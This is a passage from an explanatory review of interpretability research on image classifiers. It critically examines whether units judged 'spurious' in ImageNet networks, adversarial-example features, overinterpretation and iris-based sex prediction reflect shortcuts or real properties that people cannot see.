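It is less clear how much mice rely on that cue. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that mice could not consistently separate a figure from its background across different textures, and that the mouse visual cortex lacks a texture-independent signal for doing so. A neuron's preference for boundaries between textures doesn't show that the animal sees an object there.

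This also isn't evidence that InceptionV1 outperforms people. Earlier research cited by Ding and colleagues found that people also use spatial frequency to tell objects from backgrounds, and often take the finer region to be the object. Photographers even have a word, *bokeh*, for the quality of an out-of-focus area. People just hadn't expected a network to have neurons for this property. To show superhuman detection, a study would have to test people and a neuron on the same pairs of textures while bringing the two frequencies closer together, and none of these studies did this.

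### Cell types for covert attention

Another study used network units to predict neurons that biologists had overlooked. In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2025) studied *covert attention*, which means attending to part of a scene without moving the eyes. They trained ten networks to detect a tilted line that could appear on the left or right. A box appeared on one side as a cue, and when there was a line, it was inside the box 80 per cent of the time. The networks detected the line better at the cued location, although they had no built-in attention mechanism.

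Srivastava and colleagues examined all 1.8 million units. Some were *location-opponent*: the line and box excited them on one side and inhibited them on the other. The team then reanalysed existing recordings from the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, of mice doing a cueing task. *Neuronal modulation in the mouse superior colliculus during covert visual selective attention* (Wang, Herman and Krauzlis, 2022) had attributed the cue's effect on firing rates there to stronger activity at the cued location, not to suppression at the other. In the same data, the team found location-opponent cells and other types they had predicted from the networks. They did not find cells matching one type of network unit, which combined opponency for the cue with summation for the line. A feature of a network can therefore be a good guide to what to look for in a brain, but recordings still have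 to confirm that it is there.

Chapman and Denison (2025), in *How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network*, doubt that these units explain attention in general. People can attend to a place or a colour as soon as they are told to, without training. The networks had learned that lines usually appear with boxes, and some of their units responded to the combination, so these units helped when the line was inside the box but helped little when it was elsewhere.

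## ImageNet units that people judged core or spurious

Curve and texture detectors are many steps away from a network's output, but neurons in the penultimate layer feed directly into the category scores. For these neurons, both senses of "spurious" matter: what the neuron responds to, and whether that is a proper basis for the category. Researchers have asked people such questions about thousands of neurons in ImageNet classifiers.

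### The workers' task

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature *core* for a category if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. For example, fingers are spurious for "band aid".

They studied a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to mislead it. People find the heatmaps and synthesised images from such *robust* networks easier to interpret. The penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons, each of which averages one channel over all positions. A category's score is a weighted sum of these neurons plus a constant, so the importance of neuron $j$ for category $i$ is

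$$I_{ij} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over the training images that the network assigns to the category, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 categories, which gave 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a category.

For each pair, workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the five images from the category that activated the neuron most. They also saw heatmaps of those images, and versions of the images altered to raise the neuron's activation further. Next to these were the category's name, its definition and three ordinary photographs of the object. The workers answered three questions:

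1. "Which of the following best describes the focus of the red region": the background, some other object, or some part of the main object?
2. How confident are you, on a five-point scale?
3. What are your reasons?

Five workers judged each pair of neuron and category. If most of them chose the background or another object, the neuron counted as spurious for that category. This happened for 160 pairs across 93 categories, and the other 1,000 pairs counted as core. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons counted as spurious.

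The wording of the definition affected workers' answers. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, workers judged only whether the feature was part of the object.

In their written reasons, the workers mentioned the "highlighted" regions more than 1,200 times and the "amplified" images only 29 times. They had been told to use the amplified images only when a heatmap was unclear, so their judgements rest mostly on heatmaps, which don't establish what the neuron responded to.

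### Whether the labels hold beyond five pictures

Singla and Feizi then checked whether each spurious neuron responded to the same visual attribute across images. From the category's images, they took the 65 that most activated the neuron, about 5 per cent of the category. They showed workers the five with the highest activation and the five with the lowest among these, along with their heatmaps. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95 per cent), most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same visual attribute in both groups.

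This is better evidence than five pictures alone, but every image came from the neuron's top 5 per cent within a single category. If a neuron seems to respond to water in photographs of ducks, the check doesn't show how it responds to water without a duck. The eight failures are also hard to interpret, because those neurons may have responded to several things or to one thing that the workers couldn't see.

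Singla and Feizi tested whether other networks relied on the highlighted regions by adding noise to them and measuring the drop in accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 per cent of the images of drakes (male ducks). Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. But across all the categories, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in core regions as from noise in spurious ones.

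*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Workers judged 630 of the resulting 5,000 pairs to be spurious, across 357 categories. A stricter version of the consistency check used the top 20 per cent of each category's images and required at least four of five workers to agree. It confirmed 95.3 per cent of all pairs, both core and spurious.

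Each label applies to a pair of a neuron and a category, because the same neuron can be core for one category and spurious for another. For example, one neuron responds to flowers, which makes it core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features, 63.8 per cent were also core for some other category.

Some votes were close. For one neuron paired with the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, two workers said the highlighted region was the animal and three said it was the mountain or something else separate from the ibex, so the neuron counted as spurious. For "groom", four of the five neurons had nearly the same top images, yet workers judged three spurious and one core.

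### Comparing 89 networks

Moayeri and colleagues criticised the noise test because the results depended on the amount of noise, and because some networks had practised on noisy images during training. They used unaltered photographs instead. For each image, they averaged the activations of the neurons that workers had judged spurious for its category:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

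$S$ is the set of spurious neurons for the category, $r_i(x)$ is neuron $i$'s activation, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over the category's images. For otters, where the spurious feature is water, images of otters in water rank near the top and images of otters on land rank near the bottom.

The researchers then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images in each of the 357 categories. All 89 networks did worse on the low-ranked images, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. The gap varied much more between categories than between networks, and the category-by-category gaps of any two networks had an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that these biases come mostly from the training data, which the networks largely share.

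That is plausible, but the low-ranked images may be harder for other reasons. An otter on land may also be in an unusual pose or partly hidden, which would make it harder for any network to recognise. This could partly explain the correlation between networks.

In 15.7 per cent of the categories, networks were less accurate when the spurious feature was prominent. On photographs of car wheels, their accuracy was on average 54.2 percentage points lower when the spurious feature, the body of a car, was prominent. ImageNet has several categories for cars, so the networks probably chose one of those instead of the wheel category.

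### A feeder without a hummingbird

A network that uses water as extra evidence for an otter may still predict "otter" only when an otter is in the image. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues looked for worse cases, in which a spurious feature alone makes a network predict the category. They call such a feature *harmful*.

They examined combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. For category $k$, let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of every penultimate neuron's contribution to the score, meaning its activation times its weight. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these lists vary most across the category's training images. The contribution of direction $l$ to the score is

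$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle \,\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l\rangle$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list, angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones.

Suppose there are only two neurons, and their contributions for a photograph are 2 and 1 above average. If the directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the photograph lies 2.2 along the first and −0.4 along the second. Multiplying each by the sum of its direction's entries, 1.4 and 0.2, gives 3.08 and −0.08. These add up to 3, which is how far the score is above average. Each $\alpha_l$ counts as a unit.

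One reason to use directions is that the most important neurons for a category often respond to similar images. The five neurons workers judged for "hummingbird" responded to similar photographs, and none counted as spurious. But Neuhaus and colleagues found that one of the main directions for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are clearly visible in 15 per cent of the training images.

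For each category, a machine-learning researcher looked at ten directions. A direction counted as spurious if its synthesised image mainly showed something other than the object, its top five training images all showed that thing too, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. A second person then removed any they disagreed with, leaving 322 spurious directions in 230 categories.

The team then looked for photographs with a feeder but no hummingbird. They ranked the 9 million pictures in the OpenImages collection by the direction's value and went through the top ones that their robust network classified as "hummingbird". They kept a picture if three ordinary classifiers agreed and no hummingbird was visible. Some of the pictures showed bees on the feeder, and all four networks still classified them as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet category.

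Many of the pictures showed red flowers instead of feeders, so the team also searched the photo site Flickr for feeders. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and the direction's synthesised image also contained red flowers, so "feeder" was too narrow a description of what the direction responds to. The team found this by searching outside the hummingbird category, a step that neither of the consistency checks on single neurons included.

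For a larger test, the researchers selected 100 pairs of a category and a spurious feature, and collected 75 pictures for each pair. Two people had to agree that a picture contained the feature but not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to assign it to the category. The researchers then used AUC to measure how well a network's probability for the category separated these pictures from ImageNet test images of the object.

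| Network | Training images | Mean AUC over 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

The larger collection probably helps because it has separate categories for some of the spurious features, such as feeders and flags. But a model with a high AUC can still misclassify many pictures. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, one ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 yet classified more than 70 per cent of the handwriting pictures as "quill", with only slightly less confidence than it had for real quills.

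Pictures entered the set only if at least two of four networks misclassified them, so the results don't show how often a network would label an ordinary photograph containing a feeder "hummingbird". As a small check, the team collected ten pictures each of feeders, canals with buildings, and American flags without using any network to select them. The robust network labeled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canals "gondola", and seven of the flags "flagpole".

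They then repeated the check after subtracting the spurious directions' positive contributions from the score, a form of ablation. The wrong answers fell to three, four and none. This supports how they identified the directions, because the pictures contain the suspected feature and removing the direction's contribution often removes the mistake. It also shows that the feature is sometimes enough to produce the wrong answer. The mistakes that remained for feeders and canals suggest that other parts of the score respond to the same scenes.

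### Properties that people can't see

All three studies use human judgement to decide whether a feature belongs to the object. This works for features such as feeders and flags, but not for features that people can't see.

Suppose people overlook a moth on tree bark, but a neuron detects it from a faint break in the bark's pattern. The heatmap would highlight what looks like plain bark, and workers would choose "background". The neuron would count as spurious for "moth", although it had detected the moth. If another neuron responds to a pattern in a bird's feathers that people can't see, the heatmap would fall on the bird and workers would correctly call the neuron core. But they would probably think it detects feathers, and nobody would notice that it responds to the invisible pattern.

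Testing a network on pictures that show only the suspected feature has a similar weakness, because people have to certify that the object is absent. If they missed a hummingbird behind a feeder, a correct answer would count as a mistake. This is unlikely for most of the pictures, since two people checked each one. It is more plausible for "puck", because the puck is often tiny or out of view even in ImageNet's own photographs. One network answered "puck" for all 75 pictures labelled as not containing one. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise ice hockey players and the edge of the rink, which is much more likely than 75 overlooked pucks. Still, their conclusion depends on the labellers being better than the network at spotting pucks, and anyone claiming superhuman detection would dispute that.

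The choice of network also makes such features harder to find. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that a robust network may miss patterns that other networks use, but argue that these are mainly adversarial patterns, which have no semantic meaning and "arguably *should* be overlooked" for their purposes. Singla and Feizi warn that their method might not find properties that heatmaps can't localise, such as a person's gender.

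This is a good defence of the studies' actual aim, which was to find potentially harmful shortcuts that people could do something about. Someone who learns that a network relies on feeders can collect photographs of hummingbirds without them. But "no semantic meaning" describes how a pattern looks to people, and the pattern may still be a real property of the object. Recognising superhuman detection would require ground truth, such as a record of where somebody had placed the moths.

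### Automatic labels

Since 2025, several research groups have used AI models for parts of this work. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of units. A language model suggests a concept that a neuron might respond to, an image generator makes five pictures of that concept, and the neuron's average activation on them is the suggestion's score. The language model then uses the scores to make a new suggestion, usually for ten rounds. For one neuron, the name changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated it more strongly.

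The resulting names did well on a benchmark that also uses generated pictures, with an average AUC of 0.95. Because the search itself looks for generated pictures that activate the neuron, it is a more independent check to start with a picture that already activates it. Zaigrajew and colleagues also did this, using an image-editing model to remove the named thing and measuring how far the activation dropped. The method can still only find names that a language model can suggest and an image generator can draw, so a property without a name would probably be given the name of something that accompanies it.

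*SpurLens* (2025) tests models that take in both images and text, and it examines only their answers, not their units. GPT-4 suggests 32 possible spurious features for each category. After some filtering, the method measures how much each one affects a model's accuracy and reports only the feature with the largest effect. The largest of many measurements can be large by chance, so the researchers also took the largest effect from 16 random rankings of the images, repeated this 16 times and averaged the results. This control is useful for any search through many units or many possible names.

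Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated the search for spurious directions in sparse autoencoders, using a collection of chest X-rays. They then trained a classifier to rely less on those directions. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group of images it handles worst, rose about as high as it could in their test. That group is typically one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The result is good evidence that the search found the shortcut that mattered there, but not that every label was right. If a direction tracked a real sign of disease that doctors hadn't noticed, an automatic method might well label it spurious, and the training would then discourage the classifier from using it.

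*NeuronTune* (2025) flags units without naming the features they respond to. It compares their activations with whether the network's answers were right or wrong, so it could flag a unit even if nobody can see what it responds to. The paper cautions that a flagged unit need not represent only spurious features, since most units mix core and spurious ones. It also assumes that a unit flagged for one category can't be a core contributor to another, so it treats the unit as spurious for all categories. The neuron that responds to flowers is a counterexample, because it is spurious for monarch butterflies and core for daisies.

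## Predictive image patterns that people cannot see

Moayeri and colleagues chose a robust network for their study, accepting that it might miss patterns with no meaning for people. Such patterns are best known from *adversarial examples*, images altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these alterations contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels. Many researchers had regarded a network's response to the alterations as a malfunction, but if this argument is right, networks may be detecting something in ordinary photographs that people can't see.

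### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number, which makes it closer to a unit than to a visual property. Their definitions assume two categories, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a function $f$ scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The function is *useful* if it correlates with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

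It is *robust* if the correlation survives the most damaging small change $\delta$ that anyone could make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. A useful function is *non-robust* if such changes can reverse its correlation with the label.

A function that adds up many faint clues can be very useful and still fragile. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter in pictures of cats than of dogs, and varies independently of the others with a standard deviation of 0.1. One pixel is almost useless, but the sum of all 1,000 is on average 10 higher for cats, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so it separates cats from dogs with a $d'$ of about 3.2. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.01 would be hard to see, yet it would lower the sum by 10, the whole average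 difference between cats and dogs.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, built functions of this kind from real images and found a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful function with a fragile, useless one can produce a function that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its predictive part might be as plain as the colour of the sky. So a network can rely on useful, non-robust functions in this formal sense without detecting anything people cannot see.

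### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment avoids this problem by making the visible content of the training images unhelpful. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a part of ImageNet that they had grouped into nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
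2. For each training image, they chose a new category and found a small change that made the network assign the image to it.
3. They gave the altered image the new category as its label.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered images alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

If the change to a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly, each colour value would move by less than 1 per cent of its range. The new training set therefore looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a bird labelled "cat". In one version, the researchers chose the new categories at random. In the other, they replaced each category with the next on the list, so all birds became "cat" and all deer became "dog".

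| Training images for the second network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Nine-category ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10 per cent. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original categories in the nine groups are kinds of dog. If the test images are spread evenly over those categories, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58 per cent.

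The result with the shifted labels is more surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would have learned to call birds "cat" and would have got almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The CIFAR-10 network's answers matched the shifted labels for 16.2 per cent of ordinary photographs and the correct labels for 43.7 per cent, so it had relied more on the alterations than on what people see.

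A control supports this reading. When the researchers made the alterations with a robust network, which responds much less to invisible changes, the second network scored 5.8 per cent on the correct labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones. Without the right kind of alteration, it learned to apply the shifted labels, such as "cat" for birds.

### From predictive patterns to real features

Ilyas and colleagues infer that the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new category, since the second network had nothing else to learn the correct answers from. They conclude that the patterns are "valuable features, rather than artifacts of finite-sample overfitting", meaning they are not flukes of the particular training images.

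The inference assumes that nothing visible helped the second network, which isn't quite true with random labels. For example, a robust function might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the labels. But if the alterations raise it by 0.1 when the new label is "cat" and lower it by 0.1 when it is "dog", the function is weakly correlated with the labels again, and a network can learn to amplify this faint visible clue. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier using only ten provably robust functions. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label images, but only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing, after training on the shifted-label ones. The shifted-label result is therefore more reliable evidence. It also addresses the flaw in the definition, because if the alterations had flipped only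 a useless component, the second network would have linked the visible component to the wrong category and failed on ordinary photographs.

Another possible explanation is that the alterations encoded peculiarities of the first network. The second network is unlikely to have directly copied the first one's weights, since the two did not need to share a design. But some alterations do exploit a network's peculiarities. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for alterations that would make one network give a chosen wrong answer while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these alterations.

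| Type of alteration | Success on the original network | Success on a newly trained network | Second network's accuracy, correct labels | Second network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The two types work about equally well on the original network, but only the standard ones teach another network anything about ordinary photographs. A unit's strong response to an invisible change is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the unit has detected anything outside the network. A second example from Nakkiran needs no subtle patterns. The images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels would change its answer for almost any test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel.

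In the same exchange in the online journal *Distill*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's alterations didn't transfer to other networks and that other networks learned nothing from them, which fits their view that transfer comes from patterns networks share. This reply is fair. Nakkiran's result limits the conclusion to some alterations, but it doesn't explain how the second network learned from the standard ones.

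The weakest step in the inference is from "these patterns predict the labels" to "these patterns are properties of the objects". CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source. If its pictures of frogs tend to have some peculiarity that frogs themselves don't, it will appear in both sets, and a network that relies on it will do well on the test. High test accuracy therefore rules out a fluke of the training images, but not a pattern specific to the source.

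Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images, where the shifted-label network scored 44 per cent and the random-label network 55 per cent. This helps to rule out over-tuning to the original test set. But CIFAR-10.1 comes from the same web collection as the original and follows the same selection procedure, so a pattern peculiar to that collection could appear in both sets. Photographs from an unrelated source would be a harder test.

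While discussing a related experiment, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a mediocre network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels green pictures "frog". A second network that learns from those labels will also associate green with frogs, and will do better than chance on the test. They use this example to illustrate how one network can pass a useful feature to another, but the feature is the background, which is spurious for "frog" in the same way that grass is for "cow". The mislabelled-image experiment likewise can't distinguish an invisible property of frogs from an invisible property of pictures that happen to contain frogs.

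In one sense, the networks already outperform people. A program records which images it altered, and networks respond to alterations that people presumably miss, although Ilyas and colleagues didn't test people. But nobody can describe the pattern except as whatever makes a network answer "cat". Defining a "subtle curve" by the response of 3b:379 has the same problem.

### Whether the patterns help under other kinds of training

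*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter test, that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, including kinds that don't use labels. The paper's reason is that even a meaningless mark would be useful for classification if it were added to every picture of a frog.

They used two other datasets instead of the mislabelled images, both made with a method from Ilyas and colleagues. The method adjusts an unrelated photograph until a network's penultimate layer responds to it as it does to some training image, then gives the result that training image's label. An ordinary network produces the non-robust set, whose images still look like the unrelated photographs, while a robust network produces the robust set, whose images resemble the training images. In the original study, networks trained with labels on these sets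 did almost equally well on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, with 87.7 per cent accuracy for the non-robust set and 85.4 per cent for the robust one.

Li and colleagues added three methods that learn without labels:

- *Contrastive learning* trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same image.
- *Masked image modelling* trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- *Diffusion* trains it to remove noise.

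They then trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the robust set never scored below 0.791, while the non-robust set fell to 0.307 under its worst method. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, the robust set scored 0.880 with labels and 0.861 with diffusion, while the non-robust set dropped from 0.645 to 0.141. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

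The comparison puts the invisible patterns at a disadvantage. In the non-robust set, everything a person can see comes from an unrelated photograph, such as one of a horse. Training without labels doesn't favour a faint pattern over the visible horse, so the network will mostly learn to represent the horse, which has no connection with the label. The robust set doesn't have this problem because its visible content fits the label. A faint but genuine sign of disease might well do just as badly if it were hidden in unrelated pictures. The result shows that networks need labels to pick these patterns out, but the patterns could still be present in the objects.

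The study's other finding is more of a problem for Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that were all trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when their design was the same. So agreement between several networks may show only that they were trained in the same way. The high-low frequency detectors were better supported because researchers could describe and draw what they responded to.

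### Artefacts that carry knowledge

Both sides of this exchange ask whether the patterns are real features. The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks that some may be *artefacts*, predictive by-products of how images are made or processed. A lens flare, for example, can look like a bright disc in the scene, but it comes from light scattering inside the camera. Someone who knows how lenses produce flares can still use one to work out where the sun was.

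The riddle in the title goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits both descriptions, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Test accuracy leaves a similar ambiguity. If all the frog pictures in a collection and no others have a certain trace of image compression, "responds to frogs" and "responds to the trace" both fit all the results, and their predictions can differ only for pictures from outside the collection.

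Compression traces are a realistic candidate for such a pattern, since Ramos and colleagues found that networks retain information about compression and the camera's manufacturer. Such a trace is a real property of the image file, and whether it counts as spurious depends on what someone wants to infer from it. It could help an investigator find out where a picture came from, but it wouldn't help a biologist identify frogs.

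Buckner argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*) that researchers need a general account of the artefacts these networks respond to. This seems right, and it makes the question easier to investigate, because researchers can ask what produces a pattern instead of whether it is real. They could photograph the same objects with another camera, or save the same photographs with different compression, and see whether the pattern disappears. They would still have to find out case by case which patterns in CIFAR-10 are artefacts.

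### Confident answers from 5 per cent of the pixels

Unlike adversarial examples, which add something to a photograph, the method in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) removes parts of it. The paper uses *overinterpretation* for cases in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a category in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

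For each CIFAR-10 image, they repeatedly blanked out whichever pixel mattered least to a trained network's confidence in its answer, and kept the last 5 per cent. That leaves about 51 of 1,024 pixels, all with their original colours. They then tested the network on what remained, and trained new networks on nothing else. As a control, they also kept 5 per cent of the pixels at random. For ResNet-18, one of three designs in the study, the results were:

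| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full images. Four people who looked at 100 of these sparse images got 19.2 per cent right, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people shown full CIFAR-10 images. People did better as the researchers revealed more pixels.

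The result was similar on ImageNet with 10 per cent of the pixels. Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, reached 71.4 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on the selected pixels, compared with about 77 per cent for a network that used full images. The pixels sufficient for a confident answer often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

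The network's score of 95 per cent against people's 19 need not mean that it has a superhuman ability, because it had chosen the pixels itself. If someone decides that a picture shows a frog and then cuts away everything except the 51 pixels that best support that answer, the choice of pixels reveals the decision. A second network trained on thousands of such cut-outs can learn to read the decision from them without finding the same evidence in the full picture. The figures fit this explanation, since networks trained on the cut-outs did almost exactly as well as the network that had made them.

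Carter and colleagues argue that the selected pixels aren't specific to one network, because pixels chosen by one design could successfully train another. But networks that hadn't been trained on another network's cut-outs classified them poorly. One ResNet-18 classified its own cut-outs with 94.8 per cent accuracy, while another ResNet-18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, was only 25.8 per cent accurate on them.

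The random pixels are better evidence because no network chose them. Networks trained on random pixels were right 51 per cent of the time, so even a small random sample of pixels contains a good deal of information about the category. Some of this information is probably colour, which Carter and colleagues also suggest is why people did better than chance. But the study didn't show people the random pixels, and it gave them no training images for the selected ones. A fair human baseline would let people practise on the same kind of image.

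Carter and colleagues call these signals spurious largely because people find no meaning in them, a standard that rules out superhuman detection by definition. Their concern about reliability is more convincing. A classifier that relies on the sky to identify traffic lights could easily fail on another street, regardless of what people can see in the pixels.

### Better accuracy, less resemblance to primate vision

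For some years, networks resembled people more as they became more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that this trend has since stalled and in places reversed. One might expect it to have continued if accurate networks relied on the same visual properties as people.

One comparison uses recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers fit a weighted sum of a network's units to the neurons' responses to some images, then check how well it predicts their responses to others. The best predictions improved as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70 per cent, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The predictions got worse among networks with higher accuracy.

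A second comparison used recordings of neurons made while monkeys looked at different parts of natural scenes. It also scored the networks against five people on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per image. Of the hundreds of networks, 111 performed within the human range and four outperformed the people. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

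For the third comparison, Linsley and colleagues had players of an online game highlight the parts of a picture that would help someone recognise the object. They then correlated these human importance maps with heatmaps from the networks. A robust ResNet-50 came closest, matching about half of the variation in the human maps, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks.

Together, the three results are good evidence that the most accurate networks recognise objects differently from people and monkeys. The heatmap comparison is the weakest of the three because heatmaps can be unreliable. The neural comparisons avoid that problem, but they can't show which visual properties the networks use instead.

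It is still unclear whether those properties are spurious. Linsley and colleagues mention background textures and even labels that appear in the photographs, which would be a poor basis for recognising most objects. But they also think strategies unlike ours may be very valuable for tasks such as analysing biomedical images, which evolution never prepared us for. A network that departs from human vision could be using an accident of the data or a real sign that people overlook, and either would lower its resemblance to a primate.

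The researchers can reverse the trend by penalizing a network during training whenever its heatmap differs from the human one. This makes the network's mistakes more like people's and improves its predictions of how the monkeys' neurons respond. The penalty is useful for studying biological vision, but it would also discourage the network from using anything in a picture that people don't already think is important.

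## Iris photographs and X-rays: predictions traced to something else

People can see that a photograph shows a frog, even if a network recognises it by a pattern they can't see. Other classifiers predict traits that people can't read from the image, such as someone's sex from a photograph of the iris or retina, or their race from a chest X-ray. For some of these predictions, researchers have found at least part of what the network was using.

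The unit here is the classifier's output score, which is trained to predict a given label. A hidden neuron such as 3b:379 has no such label, so researchers had to propose a feature it might detect and test it. For an output score, the correct label is usually recorded in a form or medical record, so it's easy to measure how well the score predicts the trait and whether people do worse. But "female" describes a person, not a visual property of a photograph, so the classifier can predict it from anything in the image that differs between men and women, including things that have nothing to do with the iris.

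### Sex from photographs of the iris

Iris-recognition cameras photograph the eye in near-infrared light. Software then finds the iris, unwraps the ring into a rectangle, and makes a mask that marks where eyelids or eyelashes cover it. Since 2007, researchers have tried to predict sex (most of them write "gender") from the texture of the unwrapped iris, a task where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017) collected the early results in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*.

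| Year | Images | Could the same person be in both training and test sets? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57,137 | Yes | 75% |
| 2011 | 600 | No | 48–62% |
| 2012 | 300 | Yes | 83% |
| 2014 | 3,000 | Yes | 97% |
| 2015 | 1,600 | No | 50–90% |
| 2016 | 3,000 | Yes | 91% |
| 2016 | 3,000 | No | 85% |

None of these studies had described what distinguishes a woman's iris from a man's, or looked systematically at make-up.

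The third column matters because irises are very good for identifying individuals. If photographs of the same woman are in both the training and test sets, a network can learn to recognise her and repeat the label it was given for her. Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran the same experiment on two versions of a collection, ten times each with different random splits. Average accuracy was 77 per cent when people could appear in both sets and 61 per cent when they couldn't. The two versions also contained different numbers of people, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference. A single trial with overlap could easily score 100 per cent.

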